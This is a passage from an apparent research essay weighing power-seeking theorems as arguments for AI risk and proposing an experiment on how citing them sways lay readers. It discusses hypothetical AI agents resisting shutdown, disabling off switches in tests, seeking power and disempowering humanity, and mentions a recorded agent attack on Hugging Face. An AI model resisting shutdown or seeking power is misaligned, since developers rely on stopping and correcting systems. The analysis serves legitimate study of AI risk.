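The second reply seems right, but the broader concern could still be justified. Possible futures of the world differ in many more ways than methods of counting sheep do, and a wide variety of goals might depend on those differences. This last point is a claim about what AI systems will care about, so it needs support from outside the theorem.

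### From staying on to harming people

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: power may help an agent achieve many goals, agents may therefore pursue it, and they may pursue so much of it that they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has many goals that money would help achieve, but wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without wanting to destroy every rival.

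The theorems concern the usefulness of keeping options open, and the formal model contains no people to disempower. Turner and colleagues said they did not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. One of their examples is a robot in a room with a vase. The theory suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it removes options, so the same mathematics can imply careful behaviour as well as conflict.

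Thorstad adds that resistance to shutdown belongs to a later stage of the argument for catastrophe. It explains why people couldn't turn off an AI that was trying to disempower humanity, but not why the AI would try. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorems as proof of catastrophe. Resistance to shutdown would still be serious in an AI with fairly harmless goals, because developers rely on being able to stop a system and correct it.

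Other researchers have found that even random goals support only some of the usual predictions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) used decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires, and found that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving its current desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also found a tendency to preserve options, but argued that disempowering humans might remove options because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

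Whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its desires is itself disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent does not act irrationally by changing its goal, because once the goal has changed, the agent no longer has the old goal to pursue.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals contains "at least an element of truth", but may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. The ranking is easy in the hub example, because an option that keeps three end states available plainly gives more power than an option that leads to only one. But suppose an AI must choose between controlling a bank and controlling a newspaper. Each makes some things possible that the other doesn't, and it may be impossible to say which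 gives the AI more power without knowing its goals.

### Evidence from behaviour

Observations of real AI systems are a separate kind of evidence from theorems. If an AI agent disables its off switch during a test, researchers have learned something about that agent, whatever fraction of reward functions favours doing so. They would still need to find out whether it misunderstood its instructions, was finishing a task or valued staying on, which they can't determine from a theorem about optimal policies.

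A thousand obedient systems would not refute the theorems, because training may have given all of them goals from the minority that favour accepting shutdown. Similarly, the flaws in the counting argument don't justify dismissing a recorded attack, such as the one on Hugging Face, because investigators can study the agents' instructions, reasoning and actions without assuming anything about how many other goals the agents might have had.

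## Does citing these theorems change how lay readers judge AI risk claims?

No published experiment appears to have tested this. Researchers have varied the danger a message describes, the argument it gives, who issues the warning and whether the wording makes AI sound human, but not whether the argument cites a theorem or an equation. Any answer must therefore be inferred from those studies, from the nonsense math effect, and from how often lay readers come across theorems.

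### What have experiments on AI risk messages varied?

The study closest in design to the missing experiment changed the wording of a text but kept its content. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles about AI into two versions. For example, one discussed how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 participants each read seven or eight pages of one version and answered questions about AI before and after. The evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

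Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, though part of that drop in confidence may be because the questions about safety testing changed between the two surveys. One reading session can therefore change opinions. Results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the measure closest to extinction risk.

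These results suggest that content affects opinions about AI more than style does. But a theorem looks like an extra reason to accept the conclusion, so it isn't just style. Hou and colleagues also didn't ask how good the texts were, so their study can't show whether wording affects perceived quality.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll that measured both perceived quality and belief. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. One of the eleven was a control that claimed to show a threat to humanity but only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked as the third most compelling argument but third from last at raising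 estimates.

This is the closest result to a test of irrelevant content in an argument about AI risk, and it suggests that such content can seem good to readers without changing their beliefs. But the rankings are uncertain, and the control may have ranked third by luck. All eleven averages fell between 2 and 3. If the 500 people in the main round were split evenly, about 45 read each argument. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.35 points either way.

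The real arguments didn't change belief much either. In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent gave the same answer. The average increase, excluding the control argument, was about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round, when AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Counterarguments shown with an argument may therefore affect readers more than a technical detail within it.

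#### Which dangers move people to act?

Campaigners have mostly compared topics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Extinction also motivated people least in a randomized trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

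Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that logical arguments about extinction fail because the danger is remote from people's experience. Their test can't confirm this because it didn't compare a logical argument for extinction risk with any other kind. The method also only ranks messages, so a message can come last and still persuade people.

A theorem may also address an objection that few people have. In one survey, 26 percent of people disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their most common reason, mentioned by 36 percent of them, was that other problems matter more, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Learning that incoherent agents can lose money will not change the mind of someone who thinks climate change should come first.

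#### Theory, authority and demonstrations

Some evidence suggests that sceptics respond more to events than to theory. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent track records. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Sceptics typically did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, but they expected to revise their estimates if AI demonstrated dangerous capabilities. The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

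The institute did not assign arguments at random, and people chosen because they disagree strongly are not typical readers. But Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a similar pattern in focus groups of ordinary Americans. In July 2026, the firm's script supported concern about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, and this account had a "sizable persuasive effect". The firm also rewrote other parts of the script, which may explain some of the effect.

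A theorem that readers can't check works partly as an appeal to authority, so the weak response to warnings from company leaders is relevant here. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. One reader suggested this was because it mentioned experts who put the risk at about 5 percent. Participants had started with a median estimate of 11 percent and an average of 24 percent, so the experts' figure may have led many of them to lower their estimates.

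### How often do lay readers meet theorems?

A theorem can directly influence only people who come across it, and the best-known public messages about AI extinction have not relied on theorems. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in 2023 and still in use, is one 22-word sentence comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI, launched a video for the general public. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) complained that the video presents superintelligence as a threat to everything we love without giving an argument.

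SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a two-part warning that spread widely in September 2026. Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and a senior safety researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

These are short messages. Books and long essays have more room for theorems, and counting theorems in a representative sample would measure exposure better. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. If most AI experts can't explain the idea that power-seeking theorems formalize, few members of the public are likely to have seen the theorems.

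Field also gave each expert one of four readings at random, three with warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Changes in the experts' beliefs did not clearly differ between readings. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more.

Lay readers are most likely to meet formal content in the form of a probability, often called "p(doom)". *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that probabilities are not always the best way to express ignorance. Suppose a die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. A person could reasonably give 1/6 as their confidence that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one could. A single percentage hides the gap between those answers, so a p(doom) of 10 percent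 can look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

Theorems could still influence the public indirectly by persuading researchers, journalists and officials, whose conclusions then spread without the mathematics. An experiment on the general public would miss much of this influence.

### What carries over from the nonsense math effect?

Eriksson's result is evidence about a different kind of text and a different judgment, and most of the differences suggest a smaller effect.

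| Difference | Eriksson's experiment | Theorem in an AI risk argument | Likely change in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal content | An equation with undefined symbols | Often just a theorem's name and its result in words | Unclear |
| Relevance | None | Concerns the same subject as the argument | Larger |
| Conclusion | Findings few readers would dispute | A disputed claim about catastrophe | Smaller |
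| Prior opinions | Probably weak | Often strong | Smaller |
| Outcome | Perceived quality | Belief | Smaller |

A theorem's name is less eye-catching than an equation, but it may still impress readers. Weisberg and colleagues found that plain references to brain scans impressed readers as much as technical terms did. The phrase "mathematicians have proved" is also easy to understand, and readers have no obvious reason to doubt it. A relevant theorem doesn't look out of place, so it gives readers less reason for suspicion than an equation for reaction times at the end of an abstract about job applicants.

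Many readers already have opinions about whether AI will cause human extinction. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a similar majority in a Politico poll. The median estimate in the AI Impacts poll was 11 percent, which seems to reflect much less alarm. People in that poll also gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges, so their numbers are unreliable even if their opinions may be strong.

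Even an hour-long event about AI risk left most attendees' estimates unchanged. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after the event, which was held at Harvard. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin presented counterarguments and took questions. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, but 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points.

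There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The answers were ranges up to 20 points wide, so small changes could also have gone unnoticed. Still, if an hour of discussion moves the average by 6 points, a sentence about a theorem will probably move it much less and affect newcomers most.

### What would different explanations predict?

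*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, includes a useful test case. The argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, that they will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be competent enough to gain the power they need, so AIs will control the future. A lay reader might wonder why competence should lead to power, and a power-seeking theorem seems to explain why.

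If readers use technical material to fill gaps in an argument, citing the theorem should make this argument seem stronger. The benefit should shrink or disappear if the text explains in plain words why a system with almost any goal might try to get money and computers. If readers instead take mathematics as a sign that the author is an expert, the theorem should help with or without that explanation, and an irrelevant equation might help nearly as much.

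Formal content could also raise perceived quality while changing belief little or not at all. The research on persuasive messages in the first section allows a rough estimate of the effect on belief. If a theorem raised perceived quality by 0.22 standard deviations, and the .41 correlation between perceived effectiveness and attitude were entirely due to quality changing attitudes, belief would rise by 0.22 × 0.41, or about 0.09 standard deviations. That is about 2 points if probability estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. The true figure could be lower, because part of the correlation may come from attitudes affecting perceived effectiveness.

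Formalism might also put readers off. Jargon makes complete explanations less satisfying, and biologists cite equation-heavy papers less. An unfamiliar theorem could make an argument about extinction seem even more remote from everyday life, and people reading at home might stop. Participants who are paid to finish a text have to keep going, so an experiment should also ask them whether they would choose to read on.

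People who already fear AI may welcome a theorem as confirmation, while people who don't may see it as an attempt to intimidate them. These reactions could cancel out in an average. If half the audience rates a claim 0.2 standard deviations higher because of the theorem and the other half rates it 0.2 lower, the average rating won't change, even though the theorem affected everyone.

The most plausible result of citing these theorems is a small rise in perceived quality and little or no change in average belief. Irrelevant neuroscience and jargon raise ratings of some texts, but estimates of AI risk have hardly moved even in response to arguments written to change them. This forecast is least certain for newcomers, who have fewer settled opinions and are less able to tell what a theorem leaves out.

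### The opposite error

Readers who know about the nonsense math effect may overcorrect and distrust anything that looks technical. In the archive memo example, they would ignore the correct calculation about the third disk. They would also miss some of the best criticism of AI risk arguments, such as the technical objections that a capable agent might have incomplete preferences and that counting reward functions doesn't give a probability.

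Finding that a theorem doesn't support a conclusion is not evidence that the conclusion is false. Someone who rejects the coherence argument still has to consider how real AI systems behave.

It is more reasonable to distrust long arguments than to distrust symbols. If an argument needs five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. This is a reason to be less confident in a long argument, but it applies equally to one in plain English. In comments on the summary of the forecasting project, one reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to give longer arguments, because sceptics can just point to precedent. Another agreed but said that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

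### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could write five versions of the argument about competent AI systems and show each participant one at random. One version would be the plain argument, and the other four would each add a passage of the same length at the same point.

| Version | Added passage | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | – |
| Filler | A restatement of something already in the text | Plain, for the effect of length |
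| Irrelevant equation | An equation from an unrelated paper | Filler, for the nonsense math effect |
| Accurate theorem | The result, its main assumptions, and a warning that real AI systems may not satisfy them | Filler, for the effect of a properly described theorem |
| Overstated theorem | A claim that mathematicians have proved that advanced AI will seek power | Accurate theorem, for the effect of leaving out the assumptions |

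Participants would rate the argument's quality from 0 to 100, estimate the probability that its conclusion is true, say whether they would read more, and state what they think the theorem proves. If they rate both theorem versions above the filler version by the same amount, the theorem impresses them but they don't take its assumptions into account. If they rate both below it by the same amount, they are probably rejecting technical material in general. Readers who judge well should be less impressed by the overstated version, but only if they suspect that it leaves something out.

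The overstated version has a weakness similar to that of Eriksson's experiment, because it makes a stronger factual claim as well as mentioning mathematics. A reader who believes that claim has good reason to change their mind. A sixth version that replaced "mathematicians have proved" with "researchers believe" could show how much of the effect comes from the claim of proof. The experimenters would also have to correct the false statement afterwards.

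A study of this question should use several arguments and equations, because a result from one of each might depend on those particular texts. Argyle and colleagues (2025) suggest using AI language models to vary arguments while keeping the tone, style and format consistent. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a separate check on AI-written messages, in which researchers used machine learning to map the core arguments and confirm that only the presentation differed.

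Studies of this question must randomly assign people to read different versions of a text. In a pilot by Wilson, 79 percent of people reported greater concern after reading about catastrophic AI risks for about three minutes. People may say this because they think the researcher expects it, and comparing groups that read different versions largely removes that problem.

#### How many people would it need?

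For a comparison of two versions, the number of people needed per version is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the versions in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of .05, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For d = 0.22, the study needs about 324 people per version, or 1,620 for all five. For d = 0.11, it needs about 1,300 per version, or 6,500 in total. The larger sample is safer because effects usually shrink when other researchers test them.

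Eriksson's 0.22 is only a rough guide to d. It depends on the spread of the differences between two ratings, but each person in the proposed experiment gives only one. If both abstracts' ratings vary equally, the conversion is:

d between groups = 0.22 × √(2 × (1 − r))

The unknown r is the correlation between a person's ratings of the two abstracts, which would be high if generous raters gave both of them high marks. Eriksson did not report it, and it makes a large difference:

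| Correlation r | Difference between groups | People needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 162 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 324 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 811 |

A correlation of 0.8 would mean that single ratings had a standard deviation of about 33 points on a 100-point scale, which seems too large. So 324 is a reasonable middle value if the effect on a single text is as large as the rating advantage. The effect may be smaller, because the equation might have made the plain abstract look worse by comparison, and each participant in the new experiment would see only one version.

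Testing all four comparisons in the table also increases the chance of at least one false positive. A standard correction for this raises the required sample to about 460 readers per version for a difference of 0.22, and 1,840 for a difference of 0.11.

Detecting an effect on belief takes a larger sample than detecting one on perceived quality. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations in belief would require about 1,900 people per version, even without the correction. Researchers could reduce this number by also asking participants for their probability estimates a week earlier and adjusting for those answers. If the earlier and later estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment would remove 64 percent of the variance in the later ones, and about 700 people per version would be enough.

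Comparing lay readers with mathematically trained ones is even harder. If a theorem raised ratings by 0.22 standard deviations among lay readers and not at all among trained ones, detecting the difference would take about 650 lay readers and 650 trained readers per version. Recruiters should ask about mathematical training without making eligibility depend on the answer, so that nobody has a reason to lie.
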